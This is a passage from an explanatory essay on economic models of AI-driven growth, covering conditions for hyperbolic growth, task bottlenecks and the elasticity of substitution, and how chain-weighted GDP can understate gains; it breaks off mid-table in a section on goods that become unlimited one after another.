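Research could also be automated before most other work. Many AI systems run on computers alone, and a laboratory that makes AI has every reason to automate its own work first. Whether this would be enough to make growth accelerate depends on diminishing returns to research, which a simple equation can express:

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} \;\propto\; A^{-\beta} R$$

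The left-hand side is the growth rate of technology, $R$ is research effort, and $\beta$ measures how fast research gets harder. For every 1% that technology improves, research effort has to rise by $\beta$% just to keep progress at the same pace. If effort grows steadily, technology grows $1/\beta$ times as fast. (Economists often add another exponent for researchers duplicating each other's work, but only the ratio of the two matters for whether growth accelerates.)

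Suppose machines do all the research, but people are still needed to produce everything else. The number of machines grows roughly in proportion to output, and output in proportion to technology. A 1% increase in machines improves technology by $1/\beta$%, which raises output and the number of machines by the same percentage. If $\beta$ is below 1, each round is bigger than the last and growth is hyperbolic. If $\beta$ is above 1, the effect fades.

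Aghion and colleagues derive infinite output in finite time from automated research, which they call a "Type II" explosion, but only by assuming in effect that $\beta$ is below 1. They acknowledge that the evidence for the economy as a whole suggests it is not. Automation might fix a problem with the researchers, they write, but it would not change what ideas there are to find.

How much is in the pond seems to vary enormously from one field to another:

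| Field of research | Growth of technology relative to research effort ($1/\beta$) |
|---|---|
| US economy as a whole | about 0.3 |
| The same, allowing for the falling average ability of researchers | about 0.6 |
| Software, across several areas of computing | about 1.25 |
| Computer hardware | about 5 |

The first figure comes from a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors. Trammell and Korinek calculate that, with returns that low, automating research alone would raise the long-run growth rate of technology from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. If the population grew by 1% a year, that would be an increase from 0.33% to 0.5% a year, which few people would notice.

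The second figure is based on the observation that the average researcher has probably become less able as more people have gone into research. AI developers would avoid this problem by running many copies of their best system. Trammell and Korinek give other reasons why AI might do better than the record suggests. Developers can make AI researchers larger as well as more numerous, and an AI might find useful combinations of ideas that no human could hold in mind at once.

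They also describe ways it might do worse. Some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, however many researchers there are. Useful knowledge may also come from making and selling things, so even millions of AI researchers as able as Einstein would eventually need more data than the economy could supply. And a company that expects a rival to overtake its invention within a week has little reason to fund it. There are no reliable estimates of the size of these effects, so the past estimates in the table are only a rough guide to what AI researchers would face.

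Even where the feedback fades, it could first produce a large boom. According to Trammell and Korinek, if AI software were as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. That computing capacity had been doubling about every ten months for six years. If it kept growing at that pace, it could run 100 million in less than three years. Even a temporary boom could lead to earlier development of the machines that would automate everything else.

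Growth can also become hyperbolic when machines do only part of the research and part of the production. In a model where tasks can replace one another fairly easily, Aghion and colleagues find that if $\beta$ is one half, it is enough for machines to do half of the research and half of the production. If $\beta$ is 3, near the estimate for the whole economy, machines must do more than three quarters of each. Trammell found an error in the published proof and corrected it without changing the result. *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (Jones, 2026) then gave a neater proof, which ChatGPT 5.2 Pro had produced in December 2025.

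### Davidson and co-authors' condition

Because hardware and software have much higher returns than research in general, it makes sense to model them separately. Tom Davidson, who wrote the 2021 report on explosive growth, has done so with Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, use "explosive" for growth whose rate keeps rising, whether or not it has reached 30%. In their model growth becomes hyperbolic when

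$$f_Y + \frac{f_S}{\beta_S} + \frac{f_H}{\beta_H} + \frac{f_A}{(1-\alpha)\,\beta_A} > 1$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $f_Y$, $f_S$, $f_H$ and $f_A$ are the shares of tasks that AI does in producing goods and services, in software research, in hardware research, and in research on all other technology.
- $\beta_S$, $\beta_H$ and $\beta_A$ measure how fast each kind of research gets harder. The values are about 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for other technology.
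- $\alpha$ is capital's share of income, so $1-\alpha$ is labour's share, about two thirds.

The formula adds up three feedback effects. Suppose the world's AI workforce grows by 1%, counting both the number of chips and how much useful work each can do. The larger workforce improves software, which makes existing chips $f_S/\beta_S$% more productive. It also improves hardware, so the same money buys $f_H/\beta_H$% more computation. In ordinary production, it raises output by $f_Y$% once investment in other capital has caught up, and the extra output buys $f_Y$% more chips.

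Other research also works through output. It improves technology by $f_A/\beta_A$%, and output then rises by more than that because the extra output pays for more machines. This is why the last term is divided by labour's share. If the four effects together add more than 1% to the AI workforce, each round starts with a bigger increase than the one before, and growth keeps accelerating.

With every $\beta$ and the labour share filled in, the condition becomes

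$$f_Y + f_S + 5f_H + 0.48f_A > 1$$

The thresholds follow by setting some of the shares to zero and the rest equal to one another:

| Where AI does the tasks | Sum, if AI does a share $f$ there | Share needed |
|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | $7.48f$ | 13% |
| Software and hardware research | $6f$ | 17% |
| Hardware research alone | $5f$ | 20% |
| Software research alone | $f$ | 100% |

Fully automating software research alone therefore brings the sum right to the threshold, as does fully automating production alone. The production case is the robot economy described earlier, in which growth is fast and steady but does not accelerate. Fully automating all research outside computing gives a sum of only 0.48, less than half of what is needed.

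In a simulation fitted to trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues fully automated software research and let AI do 5% of the tasks everywhere else. Output became infinite within six years. The small amount of automation elsewhere matters because it adds to the sum in the condition. Software contributes 1, ordinary production 0.05, and hardware research 0.25, even though people still do 95% of hardware research. The total is about 1.32.

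### How much weight the condition can bear

Much of this depends on hardware, which provides 5 of the 7.48 in the first row of the table. If returns to hardware research were 1, AI would have to do 29% of tasks everywhere before growth accelerated, about twice the share needed when returns are 5. The figure of 5 comes from comparing improvements in chips with the growth of the industry's research workforce. Trammell and Korinek point out that this assumes chipmakers gained nothing from discoveries in other industries. If they did gain, automating research at chip companies would achieve less than the historical record implies.

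High returns to hardware research cannot last forever either. By default, *GATE* caps the rise in computation per dollar at a factor of about 100,000, because of physical limits on present kinds of chip. With returns of 5, a tenfold increase in research effort would eventually reach that cap. That would still be an extraordinary fall in the cost of computing, but the feedback from hardware might stop well before output approached infinity.

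The software estimate matters more for the simulation. If $\beta_S$ were 1.5 instead of 1, the sum would be 0.99 and growth would not be hyperbolic. If it were 0.8, which matches the software returns Epoch AI uses, the sum would be nearly 1.6. Nobody can measure $\beta_S$ accurately enough to rule out either value. Epoch AI's limits on further gains in software efficiency range from 50 times to 100 million times, so there is also little agreement on how long the gains could continue.

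An economy just over Davidson and colleagues' threshold could grow at an ordinary rate for generations. If $B$ in Roodman's equation were only 0.05, for example, output would still become infinite eventually, but it would have to grow about a millionfold before the growth rate doubled. Passing the threshold does not determine when growth would become fast, and the six years in the simulation start only once AI has taken over all software research and a twentieth of everything else.

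It is also unclear what counts as automating 13% of tasks. Engineers have designed chips with software for decades, and computers long ago took over most of the arithmetic in research. If all of that counts, hardware research might have passed 20% before modern AI systems existed, yet growth has not accelerated. Excluding it means choosing a point at which to start counting. The thresholds are more useful for comparing kinds of research than as levels to watch for in surveys of AI use.

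The formula also assumes that people or machines can make up for a shortage of one task by doing more of another. Davidson and colleagues find that the result still holds with stronger bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

Finally, as with Roodman's model, some limit that the equations omit, such as energy or the time needed to build factories, must slow growth before output becomes infinite. The simulation can only describe the years of rising growth before that limit, and there may be none if the limit is close. It supports the claim that, on current estimates, a modest amount of automation in the right places could start growth accelerating, but the six-year figure is much less certain.

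### The GATE simulation

*GATE*, an Epoch AI model that Erdil and Besiroglu helped to build, calculates how much computing power investment in chips and AI research makes available each year. More computing power lets AI do more tasks, which raises output, and part of that output is reinvested in chips and research. A hypothetical planner who can foresee the results chooses how much to invest to give people the best consumption over time.

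GATE leaves out all technological progress outside AI, partly because including it would have produced hyperbolic growth under many assumptions, and Epoch AI's method cannot handle the infinite consumption this implies. Any rapid growth in GATE therefore comes from many more, and better, artificial workers. This makes the model much closer to the robot economy than to Davidson and colleagues' model.

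Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth in their default simulation can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated 30% of tasks, and passes 30% a year when AI has automated between about half and 70% of tasks. This happens even though tasks in the model cannot easily replace one another. They had expected growth this fast to require much more automation.

By default the model also gives growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. They therefore added three assumptions that should slow growth: AI companies capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors think there is an even chance that AI will never automate more than 30% of tasks, and workers who lose their jobs to AI cannot move to other tasks. With all three, growth still reaches 12% when AI has automated 40% of tasks, and it exceeds 30% at around full automation.

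The investment predictions of Epoch AI's *GATE* model (2025) are easier to check, and they were badly wrong. In the default simulation, the best course for 2025 was to invest $25 trillion in AI, or 24% of world output. The large AI companies had invested about $200 billion in 2024. Adding research spillovers and skeptical investors to the model reduces the share to about 15%, which is still far too high. When Epoch AI announced the model, it warned against treating the results as precise predictions.

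Potlogea and Ho suggest that the world may be investing too little, though they accept that investors may see something the model misses. The second explanation seems more likely to account for most of a gap this large. GATE assumes that enough computing power will eventually automate any task, and that AI software can replace people in physical work without robots. An investor who doubted either assumption would invest far less. However, GATE also leaves out other technological progress, which makes growth in the model too slow.

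Whether growth is hyperbolic is therefore a separate question from how fast it is. In GATE, growth can exceed 30% a year without being hyperbolic, because a large enough expansion of the workforce can produce that rate on its own. In Davidson and colleagues' model, growth can be hyperbolic for a long time before it reaches even 5%. For predicting whether world output will grow by 30% a year, the cost of artificial workers and the share of jobs they can do may matter more than whether growth is hyperbolic.

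## Growth models in which bottlenecks hold growth down

Many models in which growth accelerates assume that tasks can replace one another fairly easily. Economists who expect slower growth usually drop that assumption. If every task is essential, the tasks that only people can do limit the whole economy, however cheap everything else becomes. How much they limit it depends largely on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how easily one task can replace another. Economists have only rough estimates of it.

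### The elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution, written $\sigma$, measures how easily one task or input can replace another. Suppose computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to nursing care. If $\sigma$ is 0.3, people use about 0.3% more computing relative to care, so computing's share of their spending falls. If $\sigma$ is above 1, they use over 1% more, so the share rises.

Economists usually combine the outputs of separate tasks, $Y_i$, into total output $Y$ like this:

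$$Y = \left(\sum_i \alpha_i\, Y_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

The weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1. When $\sigma$ is below 1, the exponent on each $Y_i$ is negative, so a task's term shrinks to zero as its output goes to infinity, while the terms for the other tasks do not change. For example, if two equally important tasks each have an output of 1 and $\sigma$ is one half, total output is 1. If the output of one task becomes infinite, total output rises to 2 and stays there until the other task's output rises. If $\sigma$ were 1 or more, total output would be infinite too.

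The economy in the earlier example, which produces only computing and care, has an elasticity of about 0.39. Its total output could rise by at most somewhat more than half, however much computing it produced.

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford, call the tasks that hold output back "weak links". In the growth model in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), they set $\sigma$, which measures how easily one task can substitute for another, at 0.3. They start from estimates of how easily capital replaces labour, which mostly fall between 0.3 and 0.7. They treat these estimates as an upper limit on $\sigma$, because firms can also replace labour by moving whole tasks from workers to machines, which makes capital and labour look more interchangeable than the tasks are.

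The share of business income that goes to computers peaked at about 4.3% around 2000 and has since fallen to 3.0%, although the amount of computing has grown enormously. An elasticity of substitution below 1 would produce this pattern, though the figures predate the largest investments in AI.

Other economists choose higher values, and the choice makes a large difference. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the research institute of the AI company Anthropic, Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues (2026) use 0.5 and note that published estimates range from below 1 to above 1.

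### The gain from automating part of the economy perfectly

Suppose machines could do some tasks in unlimited amounts at no cost, and let $s$ be the share of spending that now goes on those tasks. Relative to current output, their part of the sum in the formula equals $s$ and the rest equals $1-s$. Unlimited output takes the first part to zero, which leaves

$$\frac{Y_{\text{new}}}{Y_{\text{old}}} = \left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

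The table gives output afterwards as a multiple of output before.

| What machines do perfectly | Share of the economy | $\sigma = 0.3$ | $\sigma = 0.5$ | $\sigma = 0.75$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive work | one third | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Nearly everything | 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Cognitive work here means anything a remote worker could do with a computer. Jones and Tonetti take it to be half of what workers do, or a third of GDP. They report that if machines did all the world's cognitive work for free, output would rise by 18% at $\sigma = 0.3$, though their formula gives 19%. That is about as much as nine years of 2% growth.

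Jones repeated the exercise in an essay for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary by the journal's managing editor, reports that Jones counts cognitive work as half of all inputs but gets a gain of only 19%. The gain would be 35% if $\sigma$ were 0.3, so the essay's figure implies an elasticity of about 0.2.

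The formula assumes that the rest of the economy carries on as before, so displaced accountants and programmers don't move to other jobs. If they all did, and were as good at those jobs as the people already there, automating cognitive work would raise output by 48% at $\sigma = 0.3$ and double it at $\sigma = 0.5$. The real gain would be smaller, because few programmers would be as good at electrical work as existing electricians.

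Moving workers to the remaining tasks also explains why Erdil and Besiroglu's one-off burst of growth was so large. With nine tenths of tasks automated and $\sigma$ at one half, the formula above gives a tenfold rise. The extra workers on each remaining task multiply that by another ten, which produces their hundredfold rise.

### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol described what happens when some activities keep improving and others don't. His best-known example is live music. A string quartet needs as many players and as many minutes as it did in Beethoven's day, but musicians' pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere, or nobody would become a musician. Concerts therefore get more expensive relative to manufactured goods. If people go on buying both, more and more of their spending goes to the activity that hasn't improved, and growth in the whole economy drifts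 down towards the growth rate of that activity. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. (GDP may also miss the value of new goods, which is a separate reason why measured growth could stay low.)

Total factor productivity in American farming rose by 3.3% a year between 1950 and 2021, according to the figures Jones and Tonetti use, nearly three times as fast as in private business as a whole. But farming now makes up only about 1% of the American economy, so this progress adds about 0.03 percentage points a year to national growth. AI could make legal research or programming almost free and have a similarly small effect on national growth.

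Baumol's argument requires the slow activity to stay both slow and necessary. Recording gave most listeners a cheap alternative to a concert, even though quartets still took as long to play. Whether AI would provide a similar alternative to human nurses or teachers depends partly on what people will accept.

### Jones and Tonetti's account of past growth

In Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm gives each task to a worker or a machine, whichever is cheaper. At the moment when the firm switches, the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps getting better while people improve slowly if at all. They write the growth of total factor productivity as

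$$g_{TFP} = b + s_K\,(g_{\text{machines}} - g_{\text{workers}})$$

The last bracket is the machines' lead, or how much faster machines improve at their tasks than workers do at theirs. Its contribution to growth is proportional to capital's share of income, $s_K$, and $b$ is the growth that would occur without any lead. For American private business between 1950 and 2023, the paper estimates that $b$ was at most −0.1% a year and the lead at least 3.6 percentage points. With a capital share of 0.35, the lead accounts for all of the 1.2% annual growth in productivity.

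Jones and Tonetti calculate that American business would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth since 1950 if firms had used better machines only for the tasks that machines already did then.

These results depend on knowing what share of tasks machines did in each decade. No statistical agency collects this information, so Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how much of each one machines did at different dates. The estimates for private business averaged 33% in 1950 and 81% in 2023, which means machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

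This is the weakest part of the paper. If the true rate were half as high, the lower bound on the machines' lead would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1, and automation might explain very little of past growth. Jones and Tonetti report this test and intend to repeat the queries many times. Their estimates are also still changing. In the January 2026 version, they put the lead at 5 points or more in every industry they studied, but by March that minimum had fallen to 3.

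Workers earn well over half of business income even though, by ChatGPT's estimates, machines do four fifths of the tasks. That is hard to explain unless the tasks left to people are scarce and necessary.

### Two simulations of the future

Jones and Tonetti then simulate future growth. Machines take over more tasks in both production and research, and this feedback loop speeds up growth. But if AI continues the historical pattern, growth in income per person rises only from 2% to 2.5% a year by 2075. In 2060, people would be 13% richer than if growth had stayed constant.

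What happens in the long run depends on the last few tasks:

- If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work.
- If machines can eventually do everything, output becomes infinite at a finite date.
- If the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without ever getting there, growth climbs very slowly towards 19% a year.

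The three paths look the same for about the first 75 years, so an economist in 2090 with perfect growth statistics could not use them to tell whether stagnation or an explosion was coming. This matters more than the 2.5% for anyone who hopes to use GDP as a warning.

The 19% figure is very sensitive to the model's settings. Long-run growth is $\Phi n/(1-\Phi)$, where $n$ is population growth of 1% a year and $\Phi$ measures the strength of the feedback loop. Jones and Tonetti's settings make $\Phi$ equal to 0.95, which gives 19%. Growth would settle at 9% if $\Phi$ were 0.90 and at 32% if it were 0.97, and it would never settle if $\Phi$ were above 1. Historical data are not enough to tell which of these values is right.

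Their other simulation lets machines across the whole economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where their lead was at least 9.5 percentage points a year. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and is close to 10% by 2040. Output becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. The simulation starts in 2020 with growth already at 4.2%, so the real economy is well behind it. In a talk in May, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) showed updated results in which growth reaches 13%, compared with about 10% in the March paper.

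Even that is less than half of 30%. Jones expects that growth may well explode eventually, but slowly, and compares AI with self-driving cars, whose development has taken more than twenty years since a robot race in 2005. He also argues that AI has to strengthen nearly every link in an economy to make it much richer, while someone who wants to do damage has to break only one. AI that was superb at software and mediocre at everything else might therefore add little to GDP and still be dangerous.

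### Objections to the slow path

The model treats all ideas alike, so each advance improves machines across the board. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where the rewards are greatest. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) supports this with a different model, in which machines get better at a task as data about it accumulate. When tasks are hard to substitute for one another, capital flows towards the tasks with the least data, and the spread of automation outweighs Baumol's effect.

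But companies have always had good reason to automate whatever was holding them back, and the rate of 1.7% a year already includes the results. The objection works only if AI makes bottlenecks easier to target than before.

Another of Coey's objections, about what Jones and Tonetti's model leaves out, is harder to answer from history. The model has no separate stock of digital workers, which could grow much faster than the human population and relieve the shortage of labour directly. It also doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas, so AI cannot speed up its own improvement in particular. Coey admits that suggesting such extensions is far easier than building them into a model.

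Bayesian Investor, who heard Jones speak, disagrees with him mainly about robots in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). Jones and Tonetti think people will probably still do some kinds of work for several more decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class or helping a confused patient through the night. Bayesian Investor expects robots that can do general work as well as a typical person by about 2030, and growth of at least 30% by 2040. After that, the elasticity between human and machine tasks would no longer matter, because no essential task would need a human.

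The last step is correct, and Jones and Tonetti's own model gives the same result once machines can do everything. The disagreement is about the date. Bayesian Investor's case for 2030 rests largely on progress on cognitive tests, which he expects to carry over to physical work. Robots that can do that work probably need software that learns quickly, but manufacturers also have to build them in very large numbers.

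### Bottlenecks inside research

People expect automated research to be the fastest part of the feedback loop, but it may have its own bottlenecks. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones (not Charles Jones) models a laboratory that divides a fixed budget between machines and people. He finds that slightly better machines speed up research in proportion to their share of the budget. If machines account for 20% of spending, making them 10% better speeds up research by about 2%. As they improve further, the laboratory spends a smaller share on them and each improvement helps less.

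The gains are larger when machines take over more tasks. With an elasticity of one half, a laboratory whose machines did half of all research tasks infinitely well could spend its whole budget on people for the other half, and would work up to four times as fast as one that used only people. If machines did nine tenths of the tasks, it could work a hundred times as fast. Extremely intelligent AI that still had to wait for people to run its experiments would be closer to the first case.

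Korinek and colleagues also assume that physical tasks hold research back. Even in their most extreme scenario, faster research adds well under 1% to labour productivity by 2030. They think this is probably too low because their model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation. AI's share of hardware research mattered most in the condition for hyperbolic growth, and much of that research involves laboratories and factories.

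### How fast automation would have to be

Davidson and his co-authors accept that bottlenecks exist, but reply that growth can still explode if automation removes them quickly enough. The review of earlier models in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) gives the same condition. Tasks that only humans can do eventually limit output if the set of such tasks stays fixed, but they may not if automation keeps shrinking it.

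Jones and Tonetti's equations can show how quickly it would have to shrink. Suppose machines can do any task they have taken over in unlimited amounts, and the workers they replace move to the tasks that are left. If machines take over a fraction $x$ of the remaining human tasks each year, then

$$1 + g = \left(\frac{1}{1-x}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

At $\sigma = 0.3$, growth is about 2.5% a year if machines take over 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year, which is the historical rate. Growth of 30% would require them to take over about 17% a year, ten times the historical rate. At $\sigma = 0.5$, 12% would be enough. Even if no task could substitute for any other, growth would reach 30% if machines took over 23% of the remaining tasks each year.

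So explosive growth is still possible with bottlenecks, but it requires faster automation. At 17% a year, an extraordinary pace, machines would take over five sixths of present human work within ten years, and the last tasks would presumably be the hardest to automate. The calculation also assumes that machines never run short of capacity, so it understates the required pace.

Korinek and colleagues' paper has three scenarios, all with an elasticity of 0.5, and their results differ widely depending on how fast AI spreads. When it spreads slowly, GDP in 2030 is 1.6% higher than it would have been without AI. In the middle scenario it is 8.3% higher. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, GDP is 32% higher, growth reaches 15% a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The model leaves out any progress in robotics. The scenarios are not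 forecasts, and the paper attaches no probabilities to them. But Charles Jones helped to write it, so even an economist who stresses weak links can get very fast growth from a model by assuming fast enough automation.

### Computing power, land and energy

Once machines can do all the essential work, something other than labour will limit growth. In Pascual Restrepo's chapter *We Won't Be Missed*, that limit is computing power. He assumes that AI can do any valuable work if it has enough computation. He calls the work that growth depends on bottleneck work, and the rest supplementary. As computing power expands, machines take over all the bottleneck work. People may keep some of the supplementary work, such as live entertainment, but this does not limit growth.

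From then on, output grows in line with computing power. Wages cannot rise above the cost of the computation that would do the same work, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. This limited growth need not be slow, but computing power cannot keep growing at its recent pace for long once chips take up a large part of the world's investment.

Land and energy could also run short. In their review of objections to explosive growth, Erdil and Besiroglu pointed out that land earns only a small share of income and that people can use it more intensively, for example by building upwards. But an input with a small share can still limit growth. If land earns 5% and everything else becomes unlimited, the formula for perfect automation applies with $s$ at 95%. Output could rise twentyfold if $\sigma$ is 0.5, but only 3.6-fold if it is 0.3. A twentyfold rise would take 11 years at 30% a year,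 so explosive growth might last about a decade before land limited it.

Energy use has more room to grow, since the sunlight that reaches the Earth carries several thousand times as much energy as people now use. If energy use grew as fast as output, at 30% a year, it would reach that limit in roughly three decades. Long before then, growth would depend on how quickly people could build solar panels, power lines and factories. Erdil and Besiroglu list such physical bottlenecks among their main uncertainties.

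### Regulation and slow adoption

Governments could forbid or delay the use of AI, as many have done with nuclear power and genetically modified crops. Erdil and Besiroglu answer that the economic gain from AI workers would be far greater than the gain from those technologies, so any country that banned them would give up a great deal of income and might fall behind its rivals. Training a given AI system also gets cheaper over time, which makes a ban harder to enforce.

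Yet governments do turn down very large gains. In 2011 the economist Michael Clemens reviewed estimates of the global gain from removing all barriers to migration. Most were above half of world output, but hardly any country has moved toward open borders. Workers who expected AI to replace them might resist it at least as strongly as people resist migration. Erdil and Besiroglu don't treat the question as settled.

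Firms may also take a long time to adopt AI even where it is legal. Charles Jones points out that electricity and computers each took about fifty years to change the economy. Factories had to be redesigned around electric motors before the motors made much difference. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that firms adopt a technology faster when it saves them more money, and AI that could do a person's whole job would save a lot. It might also fit into an existing organisation much as a new employee does. This is plausible for AI that can fully replace a remote worker, and much less so for AI that does most of a job but needs a person for the rest.

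Slow adoption is a large part of why Daron Acemoglu's estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) was so low. He multiplied three numbers: the share of tasks AI could affect (about 20%), the share of those that firms would find profitable to automate within ten years (about 23%), and the fall in costs on the automated tasks (about 15%). The result is a rise in TFP of about 0.7% over the decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his inputs and got about 0.7 points a year, roughly ten times as much.

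Acemoglu's method can also produce large estimates. If AI could profitably do half of all tasks and cut their cost by 30%, it would give a gain of 15% over the decade. He based his estimate of cost savings on studies of early AI tools: ChatGPT for short writing tasks, and an assistant built on OpenAI's older GPT-3 model for customer support. By May 2026, Charles Jones had reported that Claude Opus 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, did better than any human on the company's two-hour coding exam. Acemoglu's figure is best read as a forecast of what AI tools like those of the early 2020s would add.

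### One-off gains and sustained growth

Most of the results above concern how much richer an economy becomes, not how fast it keeps growing. If AI takes over a fixed set of tasks, output rises to a higher level, and growth then returns to the rate the remaining tasks allow. The growth rate during the rise depends on how long the rise takes. The table gives annual growth from the rise alone.

| Total rise in output | Over 10 years | Over 20 years | Over 50 years |
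|---|---|---|---|
| 19% | 1.8% | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 3.4-fold | 13% | 6% | 2.5% |
| Tenfold | 26% | 12% | 4.7% |
| A hundredfold | 58% | 26% | 9.6% |

The first two rows show the gains from automating cognitive work perfectly, with the elasticity $\sigma$ at 0.3 and 0.75. If adoption took twenty years, the gain at the lower elasticity would be hard to distinguish from ordinary economic fluctuations.

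In models where ideas get harder to find, a single increase in research effort raises the level of knowledge but speeds up its growth only temporarily. Korinek and colleagues use a model of this kind. For growth to stay high, research effort has to keep rising, or machines have to keep taking over new tasks.

A tenfold rise over twenty years would be half as large as the rise in living standards in rich countries since the Industrial Revolution. Growth would average 12% a year, far below the usual threshold for explosive growth, and might then fall back to 2% or less.

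## Why measured GDP growth could stay low while production rises fast

The bottlenecks described so far limit production itself. Philip Trammell, a researcher at Epoch AI, argues that measured growth could stay low even if machines did all the work and output of every existing good soared, because of how real GDP adds different goods together. He first made this argument in February 2025 and expanded it in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell 2026). There he imagines a phone call from 2046 that reveals which of two possible futures has happened. He thinks people today should often hope for the future in which GDP grew more slowly.

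Trammell's models describe what an economy produces and how much people value it, but not who owns the machines or gives them orders. A low growth figure in these models is therefore not evidence for or against a shift of control.

### When GDP growth matches gains in well-being

Chain-weighted growth $g$ is, as before, an average of each good's growth $g_i$, weighted by its share of spending $w_i$:

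$$g = \sum_i w_i\, g_i$$

Trammell leaves out investment, government and trade, so people consume everything they produce.

This average equals the growth of well-being under two conditions. Everyone has to have the same tastes, and the share of income they spend on each good must not change as they get richer. Economists call tastes that meet the second condition homothetic. It is then possible to put well-being on a scale $U$ where twice as much of everything counts as exactly twice as good:

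$$U(kx) = k\,U(x)$$

Here $x$ is the list of quantities people consume and $k$ is any positive number.

Relative prices reflect how much people value a little more of each good. A good that takes 20% of spending therefore accounts for 20% of what people would gain from having 1% more of everything, so 1% more of that good alone raises $U$ by 0.2%. It also adds 0.2% to real GDP. Because $U$ depends only on what people have now, the order in which goods became plentiful doesn't affect it.

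Tastes differ, and the share of spending that goes to each good changes with income. A starving person spends almost everything on food, while a billionaire spends only a tiny share on it. The economists Jaravel and Lashkari point out that this pattern, which also holds for housing, has been known since at least 1857.

Unless people have common, homothetic tastes, the scale $U$ does not exist, so even a perfect version of real GDP could not measure it. Better data would not solve this problem, though it could help with GDP's omission of free online services, home cooking and clean air. Statisticians could in principle estimate what people would pay for these and add them in.

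### Food and string quartets

Trammell's main example assumes that people can benefit only to a limited extent from any one good. *When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) mentions the banker Nathan Rothschild, who died of an infection in 1836 despite his enormous wealth. More of the things he could already buy would not have saved him, but an antibiotic might have.

In the example, people at first have only food, and the amount of food grows by 5% a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and the number of performances grows by 1% a year. Well-being is the sum of what people get from each good, and there is a limit to how much each good can add. As food becomes more plentiful, an additional meal is worth less. The price of food falls faster than its quantity rises, so people spend a growing share of their money on performances.

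Real GDP growth is then 5% minus 4 percentage points times the quartets' share of spending. The last column below shows how long the shift might take, assuming that once people have plenty of both goods, each 1% rise in a good's quantity lowers the value of one more unit of it by 2%.

| Quartets' share of spending | Real GDP growth | Time for GDP to double | Years after an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
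| 0% | 5% | 14 years | – |
| 25% | 4% | 18 years | – |
| 50% | 3% | 23 years | 0 |
| 75% | 2% | 35 years | 28 |
| 90% | 1.4% | 50 years | 57 |
| 99% | 1.04% | 67 years | 118 |

Everyone is better off with the quartets, since they have as much food as they would have had otherwise, and music too. But GDP growth falls towards 1%, when it would have stayed at 5% without the quartets. Trammell and Jones get the same result when a fixed workforce has to divide its time between farming and music.

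### The same goods, a different GDP

Suppose that 118 years after the even split, people lose the ability to perform string quartets. The quantity of food has risen about 316-fold since the split, but real GDP has risen only about sixfold, and losing the quartets can only lower it. In a world that never had quartets, people would have the same food and nothing else, but real GDP would have risen about 316-fold. Real GDP is therefore path-dependent, meaning that it depends on past as well as current consumption.

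A satirical blog post, *Some Unorthodox Ways To Achieve High GDP Growth* (2024), gives a more extreme case with two goods, A and B:

| Year | A: price and quantity | B: price and quantity | Chain-weighted GDP, year 1 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1, 10 units | $10, 1 unit | 1 |
| 2 | $1, 1 unit | $10, 10 units | 5.05 |
| 3 | $10, 1 unit | $1, 10 units | 5.05 |
| 4 | $10, 10 units | $1, 1 unit | 25.5 |
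| 5 | $1, 10 units | $10, 1 unit | 25.5 |

Prices and quantities in year 5 are the same as in year 1, yet chain-weighted GDP is 25 times higher. Quantities rise when a good is expensive and fall when it is cheap, so chain-weighting gives the increases more weight than the decreases. No real economy behaves like this, because purchases would have to change while prices stood still. Traders could also profit by storing goods when they were cheap, which would smooth out the cycle. The table shows only that chain-weighting allows such results.

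### Goods that become unlimited one after another

In Trammell's second model, every good eventually becomes free and unlimited, and GDP growth never changes. He gives the example of books. Anyone can open as many copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like for free, and readers spend their money on new books, which are still scarce.

The model has infinitely many goods, each of which becomes unlimited slightly later than the one before. Productivity at making a good is $1/i$, where $i$ is the number of years until it becomes unlimited, so productivity rises without limit as that date approaches. People get utility of $1-e^{-x}$ from $x$ units of any good, which never exceeds 1. With the budget Trammell gives them, they buy $-\ln i$ units of each good that is less than a year from becoming free, and none of the goods that are further away.

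| Years until the good is free | Spending on it, relative to the average good people pay for | Growth in its quantity, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.38 | 1,055% |
| 0.5 | 1.39 | 289% |
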